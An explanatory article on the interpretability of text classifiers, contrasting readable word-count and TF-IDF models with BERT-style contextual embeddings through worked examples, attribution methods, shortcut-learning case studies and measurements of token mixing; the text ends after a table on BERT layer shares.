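# Why language-model embeddings make text classifiers hard to explain, and what can be recovered

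## Word counts, contextual embeddings and what it means to explain a classification

Text classification is the task of assigning a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters do this, as do programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative, flag abusive posts or guess who wrote an anonymous letter. Nearly all of these classifiers learn from examples. People label hundreds or thousands of texts by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its answers match the labels as closely as possible.

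Until the 2010s, engineers mostly fed classifiers properties that a person could name, above all which words occur in the text and how often. Today the usual input is a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that a large neural network computes from the text after learning from a very large body of writing. Classifiers built on these vectors are often more accurate. However, Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) note in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* that word features were readable by design, whereas the dimensions of the new vectors are hard to understand even one at a time. When a classifier labels a review positive, word features let a reader see which words led to the label, but a vector gives the reader only several hundred unnamed numbers.

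### Adding up words

A token is the unit of text that a model reads: a word, or a piece of one. A word-count classifier counts the tokens and ignores their order. Its standard form is logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a textbook chapter, set out step by step. Training attaches a weight *w* to every word in the vocabulary. To classify a text, the program multiplies each word's count *x* by its weight, adds up the products and adds one constant, the bias *b*:

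z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sum z can be any number, so the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. Solving for z gives z = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the ratio of the class's probability to the other class's. This is called the log-odds, and the classifier adds up its evidence on this scale.

Take the review "not a good film", and suppose that training has produced these weights for the class "positive":

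| Token | Count | Weight | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| film | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (bias) | | | +0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.5 |

Log-odds of 0.5 mean odds of about 1.65 to 1, or a probability of 0.62 that the review is positive. The answer is wrong, but anyone can see that this happened because "good" added 1.2 and "not" subtracted too little to cancel it.

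Lowering the weight of "not" below −1.3 turns this review negative, but it also lowers the score of "not a bad film". No choice of weights gets all four of the short reviews right. Let g, d and n be the weights of "good", "bad" and "not", and let c be the bias plus the weights of "a" and "film". "A good film" and "not a bad film" must score above zero, so g + c > 0 and n + d + c > 0, which add up to g + d + n + 2c > 0. "A bad film" and "not a good film" must score below zero, so d + c < 0 and n + g + c < 0, which add up to g + d + n + 2c < 0. These two results contradict each other. The model ignores word order and has no way for one word to change the effect of another. An engineer can add a feature for "not" shortly before "good", which Jurafsky and Martin call a feature interaction, but somebody has to think of each such feature or generate them in bulk from templates.

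Many word-count classifiers replace the raw count with TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its basic form, this multiplies the count by ln(N/d), where N is the number of texts in the collection and d is the number that contain the word, so rare words count for more than common ones. If 800 of 1,000 reviews contain "film" and 200 contain "good", one occurrence of "film" has a value of 0.22 and one of "good" has a value of 1.61. Each feature still corresponds to a word, and its contribution is still its weight times its value.

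Named features can also describe more than single words. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a review has six features, including the number of positive words, the number of negative words and the logarithm of the review's length. How much a feature contributes to the classification depends on its value as well as its weight. Length has a weight of only 0.7, but its value is 4.19, so it adds 2.9 to the log-odds. Pronouns, with a weight of 0.5 and a count of 3, add 1.5. A weight also reflects an association in the training texts, which may be due to something else that occurs with the word, such as the film's genre.

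Even so, a list of weights makes some faults easy to find. Jurafsky and Martin cite research in which widely used detectors of abusive language flagged harmless sentences just for mentioning women, blind people or gay people. In a word-count classifier, such a fault would appear as a large weight on the word "blind".

### From four tokens to one vector

Contextual embeddings come from transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer's vocabulary usually contains pieces of words as well as whole words, and each entry is called a token. The program that builds the vocabulary starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs side by side, so common words end up whole and rare words end up in pieces. "Not a good film" would normally be four tokens, one for each word.

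The network first looks up a vector for each token, called its input embedding, and then adds information about the token's position. The input embedding of "good" is the same in every text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, use two sentences to show why a fixed vector is not enough: "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too wide." "It" means the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, and a fixed vector for "it" can't represent that difference. A transformer can represent it by computing a contextual embedding, a vector for the token that depends on the surrounding text.

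Attention is the step that brings in the surroundings. From the vector at each position the network computes three more, which engineers call the query, the key and the value. To update the position of "film", it compares the query of "film" with the key of every position by a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up), and scales the results. A function called softmax then turns them into positive shares that sum to 1. These shares are the attention weights. Suppose they come out as 0.35 for "not", 0.05 for "a", 0.40 for "good" and 0.20 for "film" itself. The result is then a weighted average:

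0.35 v(not) + 0.05 v(a) + 0.40 v(good) + 0.20 v(film)

where v stands for the value vector. Several such computations, called heads, run side by side with different matrices, and the network adds their combined output to the vector that was already at "film". In models that generate text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Classifiers often use BERT, a model from Google, or one of its descendants. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, describe BERT as a bidirectional encoder: its training consists of guessing hidden words from the words on both sides.

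After attention comes the feed-forward step, which treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative results to zero (in the simplest version) and multiplies by a second matrix. Setting negative results to zero lets words interact. Suppose one entry of the vector is 1 when the vector carries information from "not", and another is 1 when it carries information from "good". A unit that computes max(0, not + good − 1) is then 1 only if both are present. If that unit is added to the earlier sum with a weight of −2, the log-odds for "not a good film" fall from 0.5 to −1.5, a probability of 0.18, which corrects the error. Training produces thousands of these units per layer, and most do not match a condition that a person could write down so simply.

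Attention and the feed-forward step together make up a layer. The network repeats this layer 12 to 96 times or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin, with new matrices each time. In the second layer, the vector at "good" already contains some information from "not", and every position that draws on "good" also receives that information. By the last layer, each vector mixes information from the whole text, and researchers have measured how much.

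The model still produces one vector per token, but a text classifier needs a single vector for the whole text. Reducing the token vectors to one is called pooling. Engineers average the vectors, take the maximum in each dimension, or keep only the vector at one position, usually that of a special marker that BERT-type models place at the start of the text. The classifier can be the same logistic regression as before, z = w·h + b, with the pooled vector h in place of the word counts.

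When the token vectors are averaged, this sum also splits exactly by position, with each position i out of n adding w·hᵢ/n to the log-odds. The result looks like the table for "not a good film", but the vector at "film" also contains information from "not" and "good", mixed in over a dozen layers, so its share doesn't measure what the word "film" contributed. The sum can also be split exactly by dimension, but the dimensions have no names.

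### Frozen and fine-tuned networks

Engineers turn a pretrained transformer into a classifier in two main ways. They can freeze it, leaving its parameters unchanged, and train only a small classifier on the vector it computes for each text. *From Embeddings to Equations* (2025) takes this approach, using a 768-number vector per text from the encoder ModernBERT. Or they can fine-tune it, continuing to train the whole network on the labelled texts. Some variants of fine-tuning use less compute by training only a small set of added parameters.

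Fine-tuning the whole network gives more accurate classifications than training a classifier on its frozen vectors. Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, compared the two methods on RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer descendant of BERT. With 512 labelled training texts, logistic regression on frozen last-layer vectors averaged 87.2% over 11 datasets, and full fine-tuning averaged 93.2%. With up to 8,192 labels, the figures were 91.3% and 94.7%. The frozen network does contain some of the information needed to close this gap. When the team gave a logistic regression the frozen network's vectors from 12 layers and 16 differently worded prompts, it reached 92.5% with 512 labels. On six further datasets, the richer input helped less, and a gap of almost three points remained.

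A frozen encoder does not always beat word counts. *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026) reports that a frozen encoder did only slightly better than TF-IDF on average, and slightly worse on one of the paper's collections.

The two uses are hard to explain for different reasons. A frozen network gives a text the same vector whatever the task, and the last step is a one-line formula, so only the vector is hard to interpret. Fine-tuning changes the network itself to fit the labels. Findings about a frozen encoder therefore do not carry over to its fine-tuned version, as *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a teaching text, stresses.

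### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

A global explanation describes how a classifier behaves on all texts, and a local one describes a single decision. For a word-count classifier, the full list of weights is the global explanation, and a table like the one for "not a good film" is a local one. Both are correct, so such classifiers are useful for checking explanation methods. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) did this in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, using a logistic regression that predicts from a patient's admission notes whether the patient will die in hospital. For one patient, they compared the true list of leading words with the output of two popular tools. SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, got the list right except for one swapped item. LIME, which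 deletes words at random and fits a simple surrogate model to the classifier's outputs, produced a list that shared only two words with the true one. One patient is weak evidence for ranking the two tools. The transformer in the same study was somewhat more accurate, but it had no true list to compare with.

Such tools produce an attribution, which gives each input token a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sorts the methods into families. Some delete or mask tokens, some use gradients (how fast the output changes as an embedding changes), and others use surrogate models, Shapley values (which SHAP approximates), or attention weights.

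These families can give different answers that are all correct. In the small model with the extra unit, "not a good film" has log-odds of −1.5. Deleting "good" raises the log-odds to −0.7, so by this measure "good" contributed −0.8. Adding "good" to a text with neither "not" nor "good" raises the log-odds by 1.2. The Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, +0.2. All three numbers describe the model correctly, but they differ even in sign because "good" raises the log-odds without "not" and lowers them with it. A single score per token can't show this, which is why Sun describes methods that score pairs of tokens.

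Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards for judging an attribution that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights do not reflect how the classifier works. In their more serious example, a judge reads a prediction of reoffending alongside a plausible but unfaithful explanation and mistakes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

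They argue that human ratings therefore cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They would apply the same tests to models whose designers call them interpretable, because that claim also needs to be tested.

The most common test is erasure, which removes the highest-scoring tokens and measures how far the prediction moves, or keeps only those tokens and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this kind of highlighting assumes the parts of a text contribute independently. That is true for word counts, where removing "good" shifts the log-odds by exactly its weight, but it is false in general for a transformer. Erasure also leaves odd texts, such as "not a film". Sun lists this among its limits, because a model's output on a text unlike its training data may reveal little about the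 original decision. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will ever meet a strict standard of faithfulness, and would prefer a graded measure of when an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

### Present, used, detected

Much confusion about explanations comes from mixing up three questions: which tokens were present, which tokens the output depends on, and which human-readable property the model detected. Reading the text answers the first. The second is different because a token can be present without affecting the output, as "film" was in the word-count example, where its weight was zero. An attribution can answer the second question faithfully and still mislead about the third. Suppose a transformer classifies "not a good film" as negative, and a method correctly gives "not" and "good" the highest scores. The model may have detected negated praise,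 or it may react to any review that contains both words, in which case it will also classify "good, and not a minute too long" as negative. The scores look the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to test the model on more texts.

With word counts, the last two questions hardly differ, because each feature is already a readable property, the number of times a word occurs. With embeddings, researchers often use probing, which means training a separate small classifier to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors encode the property, but as Saha and colleagues note, this does not establish that the property played any part in the original prediction. The logistic regression on a pooled vector provides an example. Suppose that past tense shifts the vector h in a direction u, and that the classifier's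 weights satisfy w·u = 0. A probe could then identify the tense of every review without error, even though switching a review from past to present would not change its log-odds.

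## Detecting translated text: hand-made features against BERT

A text translated into German differs in small, regular ways from a text first written in German. Some of the differences are traces of the source language. Others, such as simpler wording and spelling out what the original left implicit, seem to occur in translations from any language. Linguists call these differences translationese, and for years they studied them with classifiers. They chose features based on theories of translation, trained a classifier to separate translations from originals, and then looked at which features had helped. When researchers tried BERT on the same task, it was far more accurate, but nobody had chosen its features, so it was unclear which differences it was using.

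In *Explaining Translationese*, Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues (2022) compared hand-made features with BERT on about 42,000 German paragraphs from the European Parliament, half of them originals and half translations from Spanish. The hand-made features were 108 numbers for each paragraph, including the frequencies of parts of speech and scores from a simple language model of original German. A linear support vector machine (SVM) classified the paragraphs using these numbers. Like logistic regression, it gives every feature a weight and adds up the results, but it chooses the weights by a different rule. The SVM got 73.2% of the test paragraphs right and fine-tuned BERT got 92.2%, where guessing gets 50%.

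### Swapping the features

Those 19 points could come from better features or from a better classifier, so the team gave each classifier the other's features.

| Features | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 108 hand-made numbers | SVM | 73.2% |
| 108 hand-made numbers | BERT architecture | 72.8% |
| Vector from fine-tuned BERT | SVM | 92.0% |
| Vector from fine-tuned BERT | BERT's own output layer | 92.2% |

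BERT takes a sequence of token vectors as input, so the team added two layers that turned the 108 hand-made features into 80 vectors of the right size, then trained the whole network on those. It did no better than the SVM. The SVM matched BERT when given BERT's pooled vector, and it still scored 92.0% after the team compressed that vector from 768 numbers to 108. The team concludes that the difference in performance comes from the features, not the classifier.

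That is right about the last step, but most of the separation happened earlier. The SVM's input vector came from a BERT that the team had already fine-tuned on the same labels, and fine-tuning pushes translations and originals apart until a linear classifier can separate them.

The team also trained a BERT with no pretraining, starting from random parameters and using only the roughly 30,000 labelled training paragraphs. It reached 89.3% accuracy, so pretraining on other text accounts for about 3 of the 19 points. The other 16 come from something in the parliamentary paragraphs that the 108 features leave out.

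The hand-made features describe how a paragraph is written and contain very little about its topic. The study did not include a word-count classifier, which could have given a weight to "Barcelona" just as BERT could. The 19-point gap is between a classifier that uses these style features and BERT, which takes the text itself as input. A word-count classifier might have closed much of it.

The team also asked whether BERT's features include the hand-made ones. They trained a new BERT to predict the 108 numbers from the text, froze it, and gave its vector to an SVM, which scored 74.9%. This is about the accuracy obtained from the numbers themselves, so the network had encoded them. When the team then fine-tuned this network on the translation task, it reached 89.3%, the same as a network that hadn't first been trained to predict the numbers. They take this as a sign that BERT learns the hand-made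 features anyway, along with others. They also grant that fine-tuning may have discarded the hand-made features, and the accuracy would be the same in either case.

### Place names, bullet points and the past tense

The team used integrated gradients to find out what the other features were. This attribution method adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The team averaged each token's score over the test set and listed the tokens with the highest averages.

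For translations, the list includes "nicaragua", "bilbao" and "colombia", and in a second version of the model "spanien" and "barcelona". For originals, it includes "stuttgart" and "wald", a common ending of German place names. Nouns such as "virus" and "soja" (soya) also rank high, probably because the topic came up in only one half of the data. Members of parliament who speak Spanish talk more about Spain and Latin America, so a paragraph that mentions Bilbao is probably a translation. That inference is sound for this dataset, but it has nothing to do with how translators write. Researchers call reliance on such cues Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

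Other tokens on the list are harder to judge. A bullet point counts towards "original", which looks like an accident of formatting. A semicolon counts towards "translation". This may also be an accident, or Spanish may use semicolons to join clauses more often and the translators may have kept them. The past-tense form "sagte" ("said") also counts towards "translation". Spoken German more often uses "hat gesagt", and the team suggests that translators of speeches preferred the form usual in writing. If so, BERT had learned a real feature of translationese.

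The list does not show how many of the 19 points come from topic. A high average score means that "nicaragua" has a strong effect where it occurs, but it may occur in very few paragraphs. To find out how much a cue contributes, researchers have to hide it and measure accuracy again. *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (2023) does this for the same data by masking the known topic cues. For the unknown ones, it proposes a "topic floor", an estimate of how much of a classifier's success topic differences could account for, by analogy with the noise floor of an electronic circuit. With the known cues masked, integrated gradients showed BERT relying on features closer to real translationese. BERT could have learned such features from the unmasked data too, but the topic cues were an easier way to get the labels right.

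### Deleting a thousand words

A cue is easiest to hide when it has its own weight. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) therefore used TF-IDF and linear classifiers to audit a popular collection of real and fake news articles. Published classifiers often reach an F1 score above 0.98 on this collection. F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that are flagged, and equals 1 when both are 100%. Such high scores are suspicious because deciding whether a story is true normally takes evidence from outside the text.

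The collection's obvious weakness is that all the real articles come from one news agency, Reuters, and all the fake ones from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. Each article also carries a subject label, and no label appears on both real and fake articles, so a classifier given only the label scored a perfect 1.000. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones. About a fifth of the test articles also occur word for word in the training data. After Verma removed the labels, the agency's name and the duplicates, the score of a logistic regression fell from 0.994 to 0.981, which is still implausibly high.

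Next, Verma ranked the single words by the size of their weights and deleted the top ones from the vocabulary, along with every two-word phrase that contained them. F1 was 0.960 without the top 100 words and still 0.926 without the top 1,000. No short list of giveaway words explains the result, so cleaning up the data word by word would not work. The weights still show what kind of evidence the classifier uses. "Said", weekday names and "factbox" count towards real news, while "video", "featured image" and "getty images" count towards fake. These terms reflect the habits of a news agency and of web publishers, and the agency's habits would be the same in a false story.

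A linear model's weights directly provide the list of 1,000 words to delete from the articles. Somebody could fine-tune a transformer on the articles with the same words removed, but they would need the list first.

The linear model still learned the shortcut, but its readable weights let Verma describe it. To measure how much the shortcut hurts performance on new subjects, Verma trained on some subject labels and tested on others, comparing the best linear model with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On a random split, DistilBERT had scored higher, with an F1 of 0.999 against 0.991. On new subjects, the linear model did better. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones whatever the cut-off, fell from nearly 1 to 0.948 for the linear model and to 0.871 for DistilBERT. At its normal cut-off, DistilBERT labelled almost everything fake, although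 only 12% of the test articles were. It scored 0.9995 on validation data from the old subjects, so the usual check before release would not have revealed the problem. In five training runs with different random seeds, DistilBERT never reached the linear model's average precision on new subjects.

The comparison used one transformer with one standard training recipe, and the subject labels reflect publisher and period as well as topic, so it doesn't establish that transformers generally cope worse with new data. When Verma tested on later articles with the same mix of publishers, DistilBERT stayed slightly ahead. On LIAR, a separate collection of short political claims checked by fact-checkers, all the models were close to guessing, and none beat a rule that calls every claim true. The linear model did better on new subjects because it was better at recognising publishers.

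### How large the gap is on other tasks

Flaws in the two datasets make them useful for studying shortcuts but poor guides to the accuracy gap in general. A cleaner comparison uses the same type of classifier for both feature sets and keeps the encoder frozen, so that the labels don't influence the embeddings. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) trained logistic regression on about 200 texts per task, once with TF-IDF features and once with vectors from a pretrained sentence encoder.

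| Task | TF-IDF | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Public comments on a German nuclear-waste site, 14 topics | 41% | 57% |
| News articles, 4 topics | 65% | 83% |
| Yelp reviews, 1 to 5 stars | 34% | 43% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 59% | 79% |
| Short texts, 6 emotions | 40% | 59% |

The TF-IDF features were sequences of two or three letters, which suit German compound words, but plain word counts scored within four points of them on every task. The embeddings led by 9 to 20 points. On film reviews, the TF-IDF classifier was not much better than random guessing.

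Training-set size explains a good part of this. A classifier trained on 200 reviews has no weight for many of the words in a new review, because they never occurred in the training set. If "dreary" is one of them, it doesn't affect the prediction, even when the classifier has a large negative weight for "dull". A pretrained encoder has already learned from other text that the two words are similar, and it places reviews that contain them close together. In *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme*, Sheridan, Ahmed and Farooque (2025) list among the known limits of such schemes that they treat "bull" and "heifer" as no more related than any other two words. They also cite comparisons from 2023 and 2024 in which TF-IDF classifiers remained competitive with transformers on some kinds of text.

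A classifier trained on more labelled examples learns weights for more words. In Verma's audit, F1 rose from 0.68 with 135 training articles to 0.93 with 543, although that task was unusually easy.

Unequal training data can even put TF-IDF ahead. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) report 89.9% for TF-IDF classifiers and 84.2% for Laya, a fine-tuned encoder with 421 million parameters, over 1,008 texts from six tasks. They call the comparison "not level". Each TF-IDF classifier was trained on examples from its own task, while a single Laya model, trained on a general mixture, served all six. For the multilingual task, the TF-IDF classifier had 1,707 training texts and Laya had 399. For a task about personnel matters, the TF-IDF classifier had 443 and Laya had none.

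The percentages imply that TF-IDF got about 57 more texts right than Laya overall, and 58 more on the multilingual task alone. On the four tasks other than the multilingual and personnel ones, Laya, the encoder, was right about 92% of the time and TF-IDF about 88%. That lead is modest and isn't statistically significant on any of the four tasks. The texts are also synthetic, and language models wrote the labels, so they may be more regular than real texts.

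On one of these four tasks, sorting texts into 12 topics with 1,145 training examples, TF-IDF trailed by less than 5 points. It trailed by 18 points on Zschache and Hartwig's news topics, with 200 training examples. The data and encoders differ, but one would expect the gap to shrink with more examples. A text about football usually contains several words that rarely occur in texts on other topics, and a word-count classifier only needs enough training examples to include those words.

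More examples help less on other tasks, where the answer depends on how the words combine. Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, collected 1,633 pairs of a social media post and a person or group it mentions. People rated how trustworthy, sociable and competent the post makes its target look, on a scale from −3 to +3. Logistic regression on TF-IDF features matched the exact rating on 30% of test pairs for trustworthiness, 31% for sociability and 19% for competence. Always giving the most common competence rating would have scored 24%. A fine-tuned BERTweet, a BERT-type model for tweets, scored 35%, 46% and 36%. If an answer one step off also counts, TF-IDF scored 62% to 70% and BERTweet 83% to 88%.

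For example, one post asks everyone who believes in a god to leave so that the meeting can continue "for the grown ups only". The raters gave religious people the lowest possible score for competence, although no word in the post is an insult. Some posts also appear twice with identical words, once for each of two politicians they mention. An engineer could add the target's name as a feature, but a linear model would then only shift its scores for every post about that politician by the same amount. As with "not a good film", it could not use the combination of features to determine which of the two the post attacks.

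Even here, the scores are low partly because the raters often disagreed with each other, especially on competence, so no classifier could come close to 100%.

### Rudin's argument and its limits

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) objects that researchers mostly assume, and seldom show, that a model people can read must be less accurate. Many people would read such tables as evidence of that trade-off. Rudin's example is a widely seen chart from DARPA, the US military research agency, on which accuracy falls as explainability rises. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful, structured features, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well.

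One of her cases is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. A readable model can also end up more accurate, because people can see what to fix. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but reading the models let her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

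Rudin also argues that explaining an unreadable model afterwards is not an adequate substitute for using a readable one. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and a user cannot tell where. It can also match the model's predictions while relying on different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate model to COMPAS, found that the surrogate depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through inputs correlated with it in the data, such as age and criminal history. For decisions about bail or medical treatment, she therefore recommends building a model that is readable from the start. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most users of machine learning never try to build such a model, so they cannot know what they would lose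 by using it.

The best reply to Rudin starts from her own condition that the data be structured and have meaningful features. Text has to be turned into features first, and Zschache and Hartwig found that different ways of doing this changed the results by up to 20 points with the same classifier. A defendant's age and criminal record can be used as inputs directly, but a feature like "attacks the religious by calling them children" has to be derived from the text, and counting words does not produce it.

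A word-count classifier is also not quite the kind of model Rudin recommends. For structured data she often favours sparse models, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and Verma's classifier has up to 50,000 weights. In a 2021 clinical study, Naylor and colleagues tried sparser methods on hospital notes. They measured AUC, the probability that a patient who died gets a higher risk score than one who survived, which is 50% for guessing. An ensemble of 50 short rules reached 73.5%, and a method that searches for the best possible decision tree reached 51.0%. CORELS, the method behind Rudin's three-rule model, could not handle a word-count table that large. Logistic regression over the whole vocabulary scored 81.1%, and the transformer BigBird scored 83.6%.

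People can also write better features. In *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026) used 17 features to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a task that depends on the relations between words. "A person is walking" follows from "A blonde woman is walking" because a woman is a person. The features include how many things in the second sentence match, contradict or narrow down something in the first, according to a database of general knowledge. On pairs that either follow or contradict each other, logistic regression on these features got 96% right, against 98% for RoBERTa. When unrelated pairs were added as a third class, it got 83%. These results support Rudin on a task where word counts would fail. But the features are specific to this task, the sentences come from a collection that avoids idioms and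 complicated names, and some of the 17 features are calculated from embeddings.

These results suggest Rudin is right that the trade-off has to be measured case by case, and that a benchmark score alone is a poor measure of it. The scores on translations, 92% against 73%, make the hand-made features look worse than they are, because part of the gap came from the names of Spanish cities. DistilBERT was slightly ahead on fake news but fell clearly behind on new subjects. Rudin's stronger suggestion, that a readable model will usually match an unreadable one if people try hard enough, does not hold for text in general. It looks plausible where labels are plentiful and single words are informative, but it fails with 200 training texts and on posts whose meaning can't be found in any single word.

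The hospital notes are the hardest case, because the gap between the models is small and errors matter. Out of 100 pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, BigBird would rank about two or three more correctly than logistic regression. If that advantage is real, there is a strong argument that choosing the more readable model would harm patients. But the training and test notes come from the same database of intensive-care stays at one medical centre, so BigBird's lead may depend on something specific to that centre, such as how its staff write notes. Testing both models on notes from another hospital would help to show whether it does.

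## How much of a word remains in its BERT vector

In a word-count classifier, each input dimension corresponds to a known word, and each word in the text affects only its own dimension. Contextual embeddings have neither property, and losing the second makes a classifier's decisions harder to explain than losing the first.

### Dimensions without names

A logistic regression on a pooled vector h computes w·h + b. Multiplying each dimension's weight by its value, as in the table for "not a good film", gives products that depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. For example, a two-dimensional vector h = (3, 1) might have weights w = (1, 2) and a bias of zero. Rotating both h and w by 45 degrees turns any point (x, y) into ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

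| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: h = (3, 1), w = (1, 2) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| After: h = (√2, 2√2), w = (−1/√2, 3/√2) | −1 | 6 | 5 |

A dot product depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, so rotating both vectors together doesn't change it. If an engineer applies the same rotation to the classifier's weights and the vectors of all texts, every prediction stays the same, but the first dimension can count for the class before the rotation and against it afterward.

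With 768 dimensions, there are far more rotations to choose from. One can always line w up with the first axis, so that the first dimension contributes everything and the other 767 contribute nothing. This doesn't explain the classifier's score, because the first dimension is then just that score on a different scale. Word counts can be rotated too, for example to give a dimension equal to 0.71 times the count of "not" minus 0.71 times the count of "good". The original word-count axes are better because each one already means something before any classifier uses it.

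Vectors inside the network can also be rotated. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that each layer reads and writes its vectors through matrices, which can be adjusted to compensate for a rotation. They tested this on a language model whose normalisation step depends only on a vector's length, and random rotations barely changed its test loss of about 3.02. *QuaRot* (2024) and *ConQuR* (2026) now use rotations to remove extreme values from language models, so that the numbers can be stored with fewer bits.

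Those extreme values are also the main exception to the argument. If the axes were arbitrary, large features would be spread over many dimensions, but trained transformers have a few dimensions with values far larger than the rest. In Elhage and colleagues' 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such dimensions out of 1,280. They suspected that Adam, the usual training algorithm, was the cause, because it scales each parameter's update separately and so depends on the axes. Later work supports this explanation. In a LessWrong forum post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a small language model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent had no special axes. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the axes before training changed the matrix fitted by Adam by about a third of its size, but changed the one fitted by gradient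 descent only by rounding error.

*BERT Busters* (2021) also found such dimensions in six models of the BERT family. Disabling a handful of them badly disrupted performance, although this altered less than 0.0001% of the parameters. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links them to how often tokens occur in the pretraining data. A dimension that tracks word frequency is close to interpretable, but word frequency is hardly a reason to call a review negative. Most other dimensions have no such interpretation, partly because networks seem to pack several features into the same dimensions.

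If this were the only loss, it wouldn't matter much. Imagine a classifier that averages the input embeddings, the vectors that are the same in every text, before any attention step. Its log-odds are

z = b + (1/n)(w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

where xᵢ is the input embedding of token i. The dimensions have no names, but "good" always has the same value of w·x, and no rotation changes it. That value works just like the weight of "good" in a word-count classifier, apart from the division by the text's length. One could print the whole vocabulary with a number beside each word.

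### Positions are not words

For average pooling, replacing the xᵢ with the contextual embeddings hᵢ gives the split by position. This split is still exact and unchanged by any rotation, but other words have already affected each hᵢ.

A two-word text shows what goes wrong. Suppose that w·x is 2 for "good" and 0 for "film", and that a single mixing step produces these vectors:

h(good) = 0.8 x(good) + 0.2 x(film)

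h(film) = 0.5 x(good) + 0.5 x(film)

The two positions then have values of 1.6 and 1.0. After averaging, the position of "good" contributes 0.8 to the log-odds and the position of "film" contributes 0.5, although the full 1.3 came from the word "good".

In this example the mixing is a weighted sum with known shares, so the error is easy to repair by adding up what "good" supplied to both positions and crediting it all to "good". A real transformer has no such fixed shares to add up after a dozen layers. Its attention weights depend on the words themselves, so replacing "film" with "soup" can change how much of "good" reaches every position. The feed-forward steps also create terms that depend on several words at once, like the unit that is active only when "not" and "good" are both present.

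Other kinds of pooling don't help. Taking the maximum in each dimension also gives a score that can be split by position, with the same defect. If the classifier uses only the vector at the marker that BERT places at the start of a text, the split assigns the entire score to that marker, which isn't a word.

### Shares of a vector

How serious this is depends on how much mixing there is. If the vector at "film" were still 95% "film", the split by position would be a decent approximation. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the mixing in the 12-layer BERT-base without fine-tuning it. Their sample was 408 sentence pairs from a paraphrase-detection dataset, totaling 21,723 tokens.

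Their method, Hidden Token Attribution, asks how strongly the vector at one position reacts to a small change in each input embedding. Let xᵢ be the input embedding of token i and eⱼ the vector at position j after some layer. The share of token i in that vector is

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

The gradient ∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ describes how every entry of eⱼ changes with every entry of xᵢ, and the double bars reduce it to one number, its overall size. Dividing by the total over all tokens k makes the shares add up to 1. If the sizes for the vector at "film" were 0.9 for "not", 0.3 for "a", 1.2 for "good" and 0.6 for "film", the shares would be 30%, 10%, 40% and 20%, so "good" would have twice as large a share of the vector at "film" as "film" itself.

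| | After layer 1 | After layer 6 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a token in its own vector | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Positions where another token has a larger share | 0% | 18% | 30% |

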